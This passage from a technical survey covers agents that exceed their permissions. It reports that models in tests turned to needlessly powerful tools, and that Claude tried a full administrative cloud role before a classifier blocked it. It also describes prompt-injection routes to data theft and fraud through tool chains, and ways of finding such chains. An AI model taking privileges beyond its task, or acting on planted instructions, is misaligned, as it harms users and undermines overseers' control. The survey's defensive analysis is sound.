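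If the disputed entry for *e* counts as "no", the smallest sets with all three properties are {*w*, *s*}, {*m*, *e*} and {*m*, *w*}. Eight of the assistant's 16 possible sets of permissions contain at least one of these pairs. Under the original attack tree, only five sets were harmful, because the tree left out the payroll clerk. Broad conditions can cover routes that a detailed list misses. The Rule of Two forbids {*m*, *e*} even if nobody thinks of the clerk, because the mailbox already contains private data.

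The three conditions also forbid combinations that a company concerned only with its salary files would have no reason to ban. One is {*m*, *w*}, which lets a planted instruction steal private mail but gives no access to the salary files. Removing {*w*, *e*} breaks all three pairs, still with the least loss of function. Removing {*s*, *e*} was enough to protect the salaries from both the direct routes and the clerk's, but it would leave the assistant with *m* and *w*.

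### The pair that Meta called safe

Willison at first welcomed the Rule of Two because his trifecta covers only data theft, whereas Meta's third property also includes changing state. In an update to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe", because an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

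With only *w* and *e*, the office assistant can browse the web and send mail from the company's address, but it cannot read mail or salary files. An attacker could still use a web page to make it send customers false payment instructions. Customers could lose money even though the attacker stole no data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access includes access to any sensitive system. An agent without such access can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to the user's security, such as a sandbox. On this reading, the company's mail account is a sensitive system, so the disputed entry for *e* becomes "yes". The pair {*w*, *e*} then has all three properties, and the number of forbidden sets rises from eight to nine.

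One of the post's authors also accepted that the "safe" label was wrong, and described the rule as a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection, not as sufficient security. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" on all the overlaps.

Ayzenberg's reading deals with the counterexample but makes the rule less informative. An action can do serious harm only if it affects something important, so for harmful actions, sensitive access and the power to act become a single condition. The harm then requires only untrusted input and the power to act on an important system. Chromium's rule would reduce to the same two conditions if every available language were unsafe. Someone must also decide which systems are important before applying the rule, and a designer who thinks only about private data will miss some.

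Analyzing each harm separately avoids the argument about labels. For the theft of salary data, the original minimal harmful sets were {*w*, *s*} and {*m*, *s*, *e*}. For fraudulent mail sent because of a planted instruction, they are {*m*, *e*} and {*w*, *e*}. Removing *s* would block both original routes to the theft but would not prevent the fraud.

### Harms with no attacker or no action

Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, hallucinations (false statements the model makes up), excessive privileges, help for malicious users or spam. It also does not cover what Meta considers less serious effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

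An agent can make harmful mistakes without any untrusted input. Another of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change live production systems. It satisfies the rule by filtering out material from untrusted authors, but it could still delete the wrong database. Agents may also act in ways their developers did not intend. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in August that Meta had seen unexpected autonomous behaviour during cybersecurity testing (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

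An agent that can't take actions itself can still cause harm by misinforming a person who can. A planted message could lead the office assistant to tell an employee that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the employee might then pay the attacker. The harm from a false answer depends on how the reader acts on it, though Meta may be right that a false answer usually does less harm than a hijacked tool.

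### Product modes in 2026

Consumer agents often need all three properties. Meta's own agent, Muse, manages people's personal accounts. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, it runs on an isolated machine that hides passwords from it, while a second agent called Sentinel monitors its outgoing traffic. Prompt injections still sometimes got past the safeguards in tests before its launch. In November 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private conversations.

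OpenAI took a stricter approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts the outward channel. It launched for business customers in February 2026 and for personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the setting limits ChatGPT to browsing stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Paul's letter-by-letter method would fail because a site's owner cannot see which page the model opens. The setting also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads.

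Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised Lockdown Mode's design because it does not depend on another AI system to judge each request. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. Lockdown Mode still allows private data and untrusted content, so an instruction planted in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer.

Connected apps can reopen the outward channel. Administrators of company accounts choose which apps remain available, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page advises them not to let an app write anything unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Claude's pull request on GitHub would fail this test because it was public. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also warns that data could still escape through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

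## How are harmful combinations found in real tool sets?

A company can foresee a harmful combination only if it knows what its tools can do. That is easy for an office assistant with four permissions, but a real agent may have dozens of tools from several suppliers. Researchers have tried four ways of finding the combinations: surveying public tools, tracing data through source code, running agents to see which tool chains work, and drawing attack trees. (A tool chain is a sequence of calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones.)

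### Surveying public tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) searched public MCP servers for tools that could help steal private data through a planted instruction. It looked for three abilities that match the conditions in Willison's trifecta: taking in outside text, reading private data and sending data out.

Their program, MCP-SEC, collected the descriptions of 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers. A language model processed all the descriptions on a server together to identify which tools had which abilities, and three people checked the results. This produced 5,666 suspected cases. The researchers then tested suspected cases in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using recognisable dummy secrets where they could to track what came in and went out. They confirmed that 1,062 of the 12,230 tools (8.7 percent) had at least one of the abilities.

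| Confirmed ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Reviewing the servers one at a time would find a complete chain on only two of them. But people install several servers, and there are about 37.6 million ways to pick one tool of each kind. By these figures, someone who installed ten of the servers at random would have a little over a 20 percent chance of getting all three abilities, and someone who installed twenty would have about a 60 percent chance. Real users don't choose at random, and servers for fetching web pages and reading local files are among the most popular.

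Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains from popular tools and tried each one ten times. For nine chains, they randomly combined tools from different servers. The tenth used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server, which could read a hostile email, list the user's other messages and send them on. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked used a web scraper, a work-planning tool and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. Chains succeeded more often when their tools had related jobs.

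The success rate depended heavily on the model. In a further test of one chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attacks, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of theirs. These models all had the same combination of tools, so one model's resistance to an attack doesn't show that the combination is harmless.

The survey probably undercounts, because about 30 percent of the servers needed hard-to-get accounts with outside services, and others needed complex set-ups or would not run reliably. Many of the 4,604 unconfirmed suspects may therefore have the abilities their descriptions suggest. Later surveys are larger but do not run the tools. *Exposed by Design* (2026) lists one that classified 67,057 registry entries and another that scanned 39,884 code repositories, and points out that neither can show how a running server controls access.

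A survey of this kind, however large, only finds new tools that fit a combination the researchers already had in mind. It can show that a music-collection tool could be used to send data out, which few people would guess. But it will miss that an agent with only web access and outgoing mail can send customers false payment instructions, because that fraud needs no private data and so falls outside the combination.

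### Descriptions that don't match the code

MCP-SEC ran only the tools whose descriptions suggested a risk, so a tool with an undisclosed ability would never have reached the live test. The agent's model has the same problem because it chooses tools by their names, descriptions and input formats, without access to their code. MCP does not check that a tool's description matches its code.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. In one illustration, a tool described as a weather query also saves the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have meant no harm, but the extra actions would be hidden from both the user and the model.

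Their program prompts a language model to check whether a tool's description matches its code, then prompts it separately to check whether the description fails to match. If the answers conflict, the program uses a third prompt to decide between them. In a hand-checked sample of real tools, the first prompt alone caught only 47 percent of the mismatches.

The program found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.9 percent of all tools and 11.2 percent of those with a description. About 35 percent of the servers had at least one. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because people who checked 200 tools that the program had passed found five mismatches. If that rate holds for all the tools it passed, the program missed about 380 more, and the share of described tools with a mismatch rises to about 13 percent. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, give a range of 10 to 13 percent for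 research on this question.

Only some of these mismatches would hide a harmful combination. In the most common kind, which makes up 35 percent of cases, the description overstates what the tool does. For example, a tool described as searching local and cloud files searches only local ones. An analyst who trusts the description may add a false alarm to the list. Undeclared side effects, such as uploading the user's search terms or opening a folder to every user of the machine, are more dangerous because they lead the analyst to leave a condition off the list. They make up about a quarter of cases, or 2.5 percent of all tools. Some undeclared functions, such as a local search that also queries cloud storage, would cause the same error.

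A tool's description can be accurate but incomplete. For example, *My Credentials, Please* (2026) notes that a description can mention preparing local files without specifying which folders the tool may read. The study therefore screens the source code, then runs tools with dummy credentials to see whether they disclose files outside their apparent scope.

### Tracing data through the code

Santra and colleagues' program, ACaM, determines what an agent's tools can do by analyzing their source code rather than their descriptions. Their main example is an agent with two tools. The news tool reads an access token for a news service and stores it in a dictionary that both tools share, alongside the user's language. The preferences tool posts the whole dictionary to a preferences server. Each tool does its stated job, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it. This leak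 can happen without an attacker if the model calls both tools during its ordinary work.

ACaM finds this leak in five steps:

1. It divides the agent into components, such as tools, and channels that carry data between them, such as files, web requests and shared memory. It labels each channel public, internal or secret. The token's original location is secret, and the shared dictionary starts as internal.
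2. It follows the data through the code. The news tool writes the token into the dictionary, so the dictionary's label rises to secret.
3. It fills in a form for each component, with 19 fixed properties, such as whether the component reads secrets or runs generated code. A language model proposes further properties for the particular agent. Some answers depend on other components. For example, the preferences tool leaks a secret only if the news tool has put one into the dictionary.
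4. It settles these dependent answers in rounds until nothing changes, much like computing a closure.
5. It searches the result for nine kinds of dangerous path, such as one from a secret to an outside server.

ACaM also uses a language model to answer questions that the structure of the code cannot settle, such as whether a check on a user's role controls access to something important. The model's answers cannot override facts that the program has established from the code. ACaM assumes that the agent may call its tools in any order, which can add false alarms but avoids having to predict what the agent will do.

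Santra and colleagues collected 43 open-source agents with about six tools each. To measure accuracy, they annotated 24 agents by hand, including ten of the real ones and 14 altered copies with planted leaks. ACaM scored 98.3 percent on the fixed properties, under a measure that penalises both false reports and omissions, and 93.4 percent without its language model. Language models alone scored 81.4 percent, even when the researchers counted only the best of 12 set-ups for each agent.

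The planted leaks tested whether ACaM could reconstruct a whole chain, including which secret leaked, where it left and which calls came in between. ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1, against 0.903 for the best rival, a language model that read the code unaided. The main difference was in the calls in between. Language models usually named the secret and the exit, but failed to give the full sequence of calls 40 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for ACaM. Someone who wants to break a chain needs the full sequence because the chain could be broken at any step.

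The researchers designed the planted leaks themselves, and all of them involved secrets leaving the agent, so these scores show that ACaM finds a kind of chain it was built to find. The 43 unaltered agents are a better test of whether it finds other kinds. In them, ACaM reported 123 paths that led to running an attacker's code or exposing credentials, and people confirmed that all 123 existed in the code. It also reported about 1,800 less severe paths, which only another language model checked. Most of these let outside text reach the agent's model, and almost any agent that reads web pages or incoming mail has some paths like this.

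An attacker may not be able to use every path found in the code. Santra and colleagues built working exploits for ten of the findings, in nine agents, and six of the exploits could run any code the attacker chose. All ten succeeded when the agents used a small model with little safety training, and they also succeeded with Claude Haiku 4.5 once the researchers phrased the prompts more subtly. The researchers did not try stronger models. Two of the exploits would work with any model because the agent ran code hidden in a tampered file at startup, but the attacker would first need a way to write to that file.

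Two of the ten findings depended entirely on the properties that the language model proposed for each agent. In one of these, an agent treated its identity check as optional and returned other customers' records in two of four attempts. Four more findings needed these properties to describe the full chain. The 19 fixed properties alone would have been enough to find only four of the ten.

ACaM needs the source code, which must be in Python. It cannot inspect code on a remote server, and many companies would connect to a supplier's tools through such a server. It marks code it cannot analyse as "unknown", which makes the gap visible. The gap is less visible when a program builds a file's name as it runs. ACaM cannot determine which file the program will open and treats the contents as not secret, so it can miss a leak.

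*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports that older code analysers look for the standard places where outside input enters a web application, and often miss the many ways in which MCP servers register their tools. The programming language can also affect what an analyser finds. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. A code analyser caught both of the Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, while running the JavaScript servers in a sandbox exposed all seven.

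### Running the chains

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) uses both code and live tests to find harmful combinations. In its leading example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but if the download is malicious, the attacker's code runs on the user's machine.

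ChainFuzzer builds such chains backwards from the harm, as an analyst does with a fault tree. It first looks for tools whose input can reach one of five dangerous operations:

- running a system command
- running program code
- requesting a web address
- querying a database
- filling in a page template that can contain code

It then looks for other tools whose results could become that input, directly or through stored data such as a file. A language model discards chains it rates as too implausible for any real task.

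Next, ChainFuzzer writes a request meant to lead the agent through the chain. If the agent takes a different route, the program compares the actual calls with the planned ones and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row. In a sample of 200 chains, these revisions raised the share of runs that followed the plan from 27 to 95 percent. Finally, the program inserts hostile input, varying it if the model refuses, and checks whether the input takes effect at the dangerous operation.

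Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. It identified 2,388 possible tool chains and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing every tool separately would have found only 63.

In 225 cases, the hostile input came from the user, and these matter most for a service open to strangers. The other 140, where it came from outside material such as a web page, are more relevant to an office assistant used only by employees. Even in those cases, ChainFuzzer had tuned the user's request to lead the agent through the chain. The results therefore show that these chains work once an agent follows them, but they don't measure how often ordinary requests would set them off.

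Wu and colleagues checked the 200 sampled chains by hand and found that every link was correct in 183. They did not measure how many real chains the program missed. It probably missed some, because the five dangerous operations do not include emailing the salary table to an outsider, and because the plausibility filter is likely to discard the chains that nobody would think of. Wu and colleagues' example is a tool that summarises a document followed by one that creates a database index. Zhao and colleagues' failed music-collection chain suggests that odd sequences are harder to exploit. But ten failures with one set-up are weak grounds for ignoring such chains altogether, since a planted instruction can include its own reason for an odd sequence.

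A confirmed chain may also contain more tools than are needed to cause the harm. For example, if the user's request already includes the address of the hostile patch, the agent doesn't need the search tool. The analyst still has to reduce each chain to a minimal harmful set.

### Drawing trees for a particular agent

Experts can instead start from the harms that would matter most to a particular user. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) does this for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, edit files, browse the web and send messages. The user in its example is a hypothetical developer who runs a booking website alone and lets the agent answer customers' emails and query the customer database.

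The analysts first draw a diagram that shows how data moves through the system and includes the people outside it. They use it to list everything worth protecting, and ask the people responsible for the system how much damage losing each one would do. They build an attack tree for each harm from the diagram and published catalogues of threats to AI systems. The OpenClaw study identified nine harms and rated the risk of each from 1 to 9 by combining its likelihood with the damage it would do.

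A customer could steal customer data by hiding an instruction in an email attachment. With the default settings, this risk is rated 9. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access leaves the rating at 9, because the mail tool works outside the sandbox. The data can also leave through the developer's chat app, which automatically loads images from any web address in the agent's messages. The rating drops to 3 if the agent can email only approved addresses and a filter cleans the web addresses in its messages. Experts assigned these ratings by judgment, without attacking a running system. Their reasoning matches the office example, where removing *e* alone did not stop the leak because the data could still leave through *w*.

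Another harm on the list involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent writes a database command that omits the "unpaid" condition. The command cancels paid bookings too, and customers receive cancellation notices. The harmful combination is a mistake by the model and permission to change the database. An analyst who starts by asking what could damage the database might find this combination, but a search for planted instructions would not.

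Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree can be only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues allow. One catalogue, *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), lists 38 threats to MCP systems, including data theft through chains of individually harmless tools. It includes a threat only if somebody has documented a successful attack, in a laboratory or in real use. This rule excludes speculation, but also every combination that nobody has tried yet.

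Language models can draw the trees faster than people. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several models read an application's code, propose threats, build a tree for each threat and suggest defences. Across seven applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of models rated the threats, trees and defences between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. The system was much worse at matching its attack steps to known techniques, and only 29 percent of the matches were judged defensible. A single prompt to the same model did as well or better on individual items but covered less, so the larger system's main benefit is breadth.

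Leo and colleagues do not claim that the trees are formally sound, and they expect experts to review them. The ratings cover only what the trees contain and don't estimate what is missing. Reviewers also have more difficulty noticing a missing step than a wrong one, because they have to think of the missing step themselves.

### Finding combinations that nobody expected

How much each method can discover depends on what its designers decided beforehand:

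| Method | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-SEC | Three abilities | Which tools have them |
| ACaM | 19 properties and nine kinds of path | Routes between tools, and extra properties for each agent |
| ChainFuzzer | Five dangerous operations | Which tools lead to them |
| MATRA | Catalogues of known techniques | Which harms matter, and any route the analysts notice |
| ThreatForest | The form of the trees | Threats and steps that the models propose |

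MCP-SEC mostly confirms combinations that were already expected. ChainFuzzer can find unexpected routes, but only to expected dangers. ACaM and the two tree methods can also suggest new kinds of harm. ACaM's suggestions are the best supported because the program checks them against the code, whereas a branch suggested by ThreatForest is a guess until someone examines it.

The payroll clerk who answers questions by mail is a useful test of these methods, because the office assistant's original tree left the clerk out. No code describes the clerk, so ACaM could not trace the route from the salary files through the clerk to the assistant. ChainFuzzer could find this route only if someone played the clerk during the test and sending mail counted as a dangerous operation. MATRA's data-flow diagram can include people, so an analyst who interviewed the payroll department might well draw the missing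 arrow. MCP-SEC, like the Rule of Two, would flag {*m*, *e*} without any information about the clerk.

The methods miss different harmful combinations, so a company can merge their lists. It should first test any doubtful set, because each false alarm left on the merged list may lead the company to remove a permission the agent could safely have kept.

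## Can an agent be given enough permissions for its task and no harmful combination?

Once a company has a list of harmful combinations, it can accept any grant that lets the agent do its task and contains no minimal harmful set. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets of permissions that are enough for the task but would not be if any member were removed. Let M₁, …, Mₖ be the minimal harmful sets. A grant G is acceptable if Sⱼ ⊆ G for at least one j and Mᵢ ⊈ G for every i.

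The company needs to check only the minimal sufficient sets. Any acceptable grant contains one of them, and taking permissions away from a safe grant leaves it safe, so that minimal set is acceptable too. If every minimal sufficient set contains a minimal harmful set, no fixed grant will work.

Suppose the payroll clerk no longer sends salary figures by mail, so that the minimal harmful sets for the salary leak are {*w*, *s*} and {*m*, *s*, *e*} again. Here are three tasks for the office assistant:

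| Task | Permissions needed | Harmful set inside |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to suppliers' mail | *m*, *e* | None |
| Compare salaries with an industry website | *w*, *s* | {*w*, *s*} |
| Answer a bank that asks what an employee earns | *m*, *s*, *e* | {*m*, *s*, *e*} |

All three grants satisfy least privilege, but only the first is acceptable, and only with respect to this harm. If the company also wants to prevent fraudulent mail, {*m*, *e*} is itself a minimal harmful set.

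The assistant can do the website task without holding a harmful combination of permissions at any one time, if it reads the site first and loses its web access before it opens the salary files. Reordering doesn't help with the bank's question, because the assistant has to read an outsider's text, look up a salary and then write to an outsider.

### Narrowing a permission

Permission *e* lets the assistant send mail to any address. The company could split it into *e*₁, for mail to colleagues, and *e*₂, for mail to outsiders. The minimal harmful set then becomes {*m*, *s*, *e*₂}. An assistant with *m*, *s* and *e*₁ can answer employees' questions about pay but cannot mail the table to an attacker. The company also has to strip external images from mail to colleagues to prevent a leak like the one in Copilot Cowork.

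Answering the bank's question requires *e*₂, so this division doesn't solve the problem. But an employee could choose one salary record and one bank address, and the company could limit the assistant to those during the task. A planted instruction could then at most make the assistant send that bank the wrong answer or the salary the bank asked about. This works only if the employee makes both choices, because if the assistant took the record and the address from the letter, the letter's author would in effect be choosing them.

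Surapani and colleagues list several levels at which designers can apply least privilege. Designers can limit which tools the agent sees, whether it may use a tool at the current step, the details of a call (such as its recipient or amount), how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits. Some recent systems work out these limits from the user's written request. Surapani and colleagues warn that the request may be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may lead the system to grant broader permissions than the user intended.

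Narrow grants also go out of date quickly. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, on every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to reading that repository would have stopped the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated through the Pac-Man repository. But the user's next request may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may concern a different repository.

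### Splitting the work between sessions

The assistant could also handle the bank's question in two sessions. In the first, it has only *m*, and it reads the letter and writes a note about what the bank wants. In the second, it has *s* and *e*, and it replies after reading the note but not the letter. Neither session has a harmful set of permissions. But if the note can contain any text, it can carry the planted instruction into the second session, and the two sessions together are as dangerous as one session with all three permissions.

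The note must therefore be too restricted to hold an instruction. For example, the first session could fill in a form with an employee number and the name of a bank from the company's own list. Ordinary software would check both entries and look up the bank's address, and the second session could write only to that address. An attacker's letter could still cause the assistant to send one person's salary to a real bank that hadn't asked for it, but that leak would be much smaller than the whole table reaching the attacker.

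Parkinson and colleagues make the same point about sessions in general. A task such as moving private code to a public repository needs either an exception that the owner approves or a trusted hand-off that cleans the material first. Starting a new session isn't enough if it ends up with the same dangerous properties.

Their proposal gives an agent a few standing permissions and lets it borrow others for limited periods. A separate program issues the permissions and refuses any request that would complete a forbidden combination, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It counts every permission the session has ever held, because "information read into a context outlives the authority that reads it". In a simulated attack, a planted issue makes the agent borrow read access to eight private repositories, one after another. Partway through, the agent also requests write access to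 a public repository. The program refuses, and refuses again about 15 minutes after the read access has ended. The simulation illustrates the rules with made-up settings and no real model.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a similar mixture for companies. It combines a limit for each role, a classifier that judges what the current task needs, and a list of combinations that company policy forbids.

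### When no grant is the smallest

Descriptions of least privilege usually treat each task as having one smallest sufficient set of permissions. Xu (2026) tested this in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for developers. The Microsoft table has 22,305 entries and 919 permissions. It covers Microsoft Graph, which programs use to access mail, files and accounts in Microsoft's office products. The Google tables cover 23,852 operations in 517 programming interfaces.

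For each operation, the tables list the permissions that allow it, and any one of them is enough. A grant for a whole task must therefore include at least one permission from each operation's list. Choosing these permissions is the hitting set problem again, with the operations' lists in place of the minimal harmful sets. Xu's program found all the minimal solutions for every task.

Xu then compared the solutions by what they allow, including operations the task doesn't need. One grant is smaller than another only if the other also allows everything it allows. If each allows something the other doesn't, neither is smaller.

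On Microsoft Graph, 29.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks had no single smallest grant, depending on the type of login (the highest figure comes from only 24 tasks). For Google, it was 3.2 percent of 2,822 tasks. Xu built the tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, so these rates don't measure how often working agents face the problem.

One of the Google tasks is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a database service. Either of two permissions is enough:

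| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

Xu identifies changes mainly from the type of web request, which may be why a "read-only" permission is listed as allowing some. A company worried about planted instructions altering its data has reason to prefer the second permission. If it is more worried about leaks, the first is probably better because it reaches fewer services. The list of harmful combinations can therefore be used to choose between permissions when least privilege doesn't favor either. A program should also check every minimal grant, because the first one it finds may contain a harmful combination when another doesn't.

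Microsoft labels almost every permission with a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the labels often don't help with this choice. In the two main types of login, 67.4 and 74.4 percent of such pairs have the same level. For one task, a permission that gives access to 355 operations and another that gives access to 11 are both at level 4. Microsoft could remove the dilemma by creating a new permission that allows only what the two have in common, which always includes the task.

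Xu also gave six frontier models a series of tasks, each with a shuffled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and told them to pick the grant that added the least authority. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0 percent of 1,708 decisions, which would be a nearly perfect score on an ordinary test of least privilege. But Xu also compared the grants on four measures, the three in the table and whether the grant reached any administrative functions. In 22.1 percent of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good as the model's choice on all four measures and better on at least one.

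In a separate test where the list contained only minimal grants, models shown just the permissions' names chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6 percent of the time. When the list also gave the number of operations, they chose it 79.9 percent of the time. Agents normally see only the names when they request permissions, so adding the numbers would be an easy improvement.

Acquiring permissions one step at a time adds few unnecessary ones, at least with Google's tables. A program that took the narrowest option at each step ended up with the smallest grant for the whole job in at least 98.8 percent of simulated workflows. But the smallest grant can still be harmful. In the bank's case, a reviewer who looked at each step separately would approve *m*, then *s*, then *e*, which are harmful in combination.

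### What agents do with spare permissions

Companies often give an agent more permissions than a single task needs because the same agent does many tasks. An analysis of harmful permission combinations assumes that an attacker will make the agent use every permission it has. Even without an attacker, agents in tests often use more permissions than they need.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which checks and records the change, or write directly to the database and skip the checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call would have worked.

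Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool in over 30 percent of scenarios before they had tried all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made this more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a more powerful tool in only five scenarios, but turned to one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two. These figures exclude cases in which a model turned to a powerful tool after trying each ordinary tool once, even though a retry would have been enough.

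Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop them from using needlessly powerful tools. For one small Qwen model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent but raised the use of such tools from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Refusing harmful requests and choosing less powerful tools for legitimate ones seem to be separate behaviours. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of needlessly powerful tools to 27.0 percent.

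Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios with a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels cut the early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce it. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until each ordinary tool had failed once. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. In the largest improvement, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

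The problem also occurs outside tests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes incidents inside the company, including one in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and a classifier blocked the attempt.

Agents also read more private data than they need. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools for each area. A request to check a bank balance needs one tool, but a model might also fetch the transaction history and card details. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the request required. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and about 2.7 for vague ones. People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls considered 71 percent unwanted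 and 12 percent wanted.

Zhang and colleagues tested five changes to the prompt. Only a list of exactly the permitted tools removed the extra calls without causing the models to omit necessary ones. When the researchers added unnecessary tools to the list, extra calls increased roughly in proportion, while the models made the necessary calls about as often as before. So a nearly correct list offers only partial protection, and whoever writes an exact one has to know what the task needs.

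If the office assistant has *s* when it doesn't need it, it could include salary figures in a reply to a supplier even without a planted instruction. The narrow definition of harm used here doesn't cover that, but the company would probably want to prevent it too.

### Computing a small grant

A program can find out which tools a task needs by removing some and checking whether the agent still succeeds. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *PRISM*, using a test environment that they reset before each run. An agent with dozens of tools has too many subsets to try, so they make 512 runs per benchmark and train a model on the results to predict success with other subsets. They group similar tasks into roles, each with its own list of tools. Before the agent starts a new task, a program reads the task description and assigns a role.

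Across 325 tasks in three benchmarks, the average number of tools fell from 45.7 to 9.9. Task success fell slightly, from 79.4 to 78.2 percent, which may be due to chance. In 486 tests with planted instructions, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action 6.1 percent of the time, down from 58.2 percent. Most of the remaining failures occurred in tasks that needed permission to write. The bank's question involves that kind of task, and removing unnecessary tools doesn't help with it.

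One example from Luo and colleagues shows why usage records are a poor guide to which tools an agent needs. An operations assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. In 31 percent of runs with full access, it used a tool that can run any command, so an administrator relying on the records might keep that tool. When the researchers removed it, the assistant read copies of the logs through a file-reading tool and succeeded about as often. Removing the file-reading tool cut the success rate from 93 to 5 percent.

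After the cuts, the only high-risk tool left to an attacker was the one that files bug reports. That is a great improvement, but the remaining permissions may still be harmful together. An attacker can plant text in the logs, the file-reading tool may reach private files, and the bug report can leak their contents if outsiders can read it.

These results come from simulated environments and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A more skilled model might need fewer tools, but it might also do more with the ones it keeps. Luo and colleagues add that success will fall if the agent starts receiving new kinds of tasks and nobody updates the roles.

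*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which permissions to grant for each request. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers it. The user approves the set, and MiniScope blocks any call outside it. This adds only a few percent to the running time. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the permissions instead, the best commercial ones found the smallest set at most 83 percent of the time.

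A solver of this kind could also rule out harmful combinations. Let *x*ₚ be 1 if the company grants permission *p* and 0 if it doesn't. For each operation in the plan, at least one permission that allows it must have *x*ₚ = 1. For each minimal harmful set *M*, the designer adds a second requirement:

Σ *x*ₚ ≤ |*M*| − 1, summing over the permissions *p* in *M*

For the bank's question, the task requires *x*ₘ, *x*ₛ and *x*ₑ all to be 1, so their sum is 3, but the limit for {*m*, *s*, *e*} is 2. The solver would report that no grant meets both conditions. Before the assistant started, the company would know that it had to narrow a permission, split the task or involve a person.

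MiniScope's calculation depends on a sound plan. If planted text has already changed the plan, the solver finds the smallest permission grant that accomplishes what the attacker wants, and the user has to notice the change.

### Human approval as a condition

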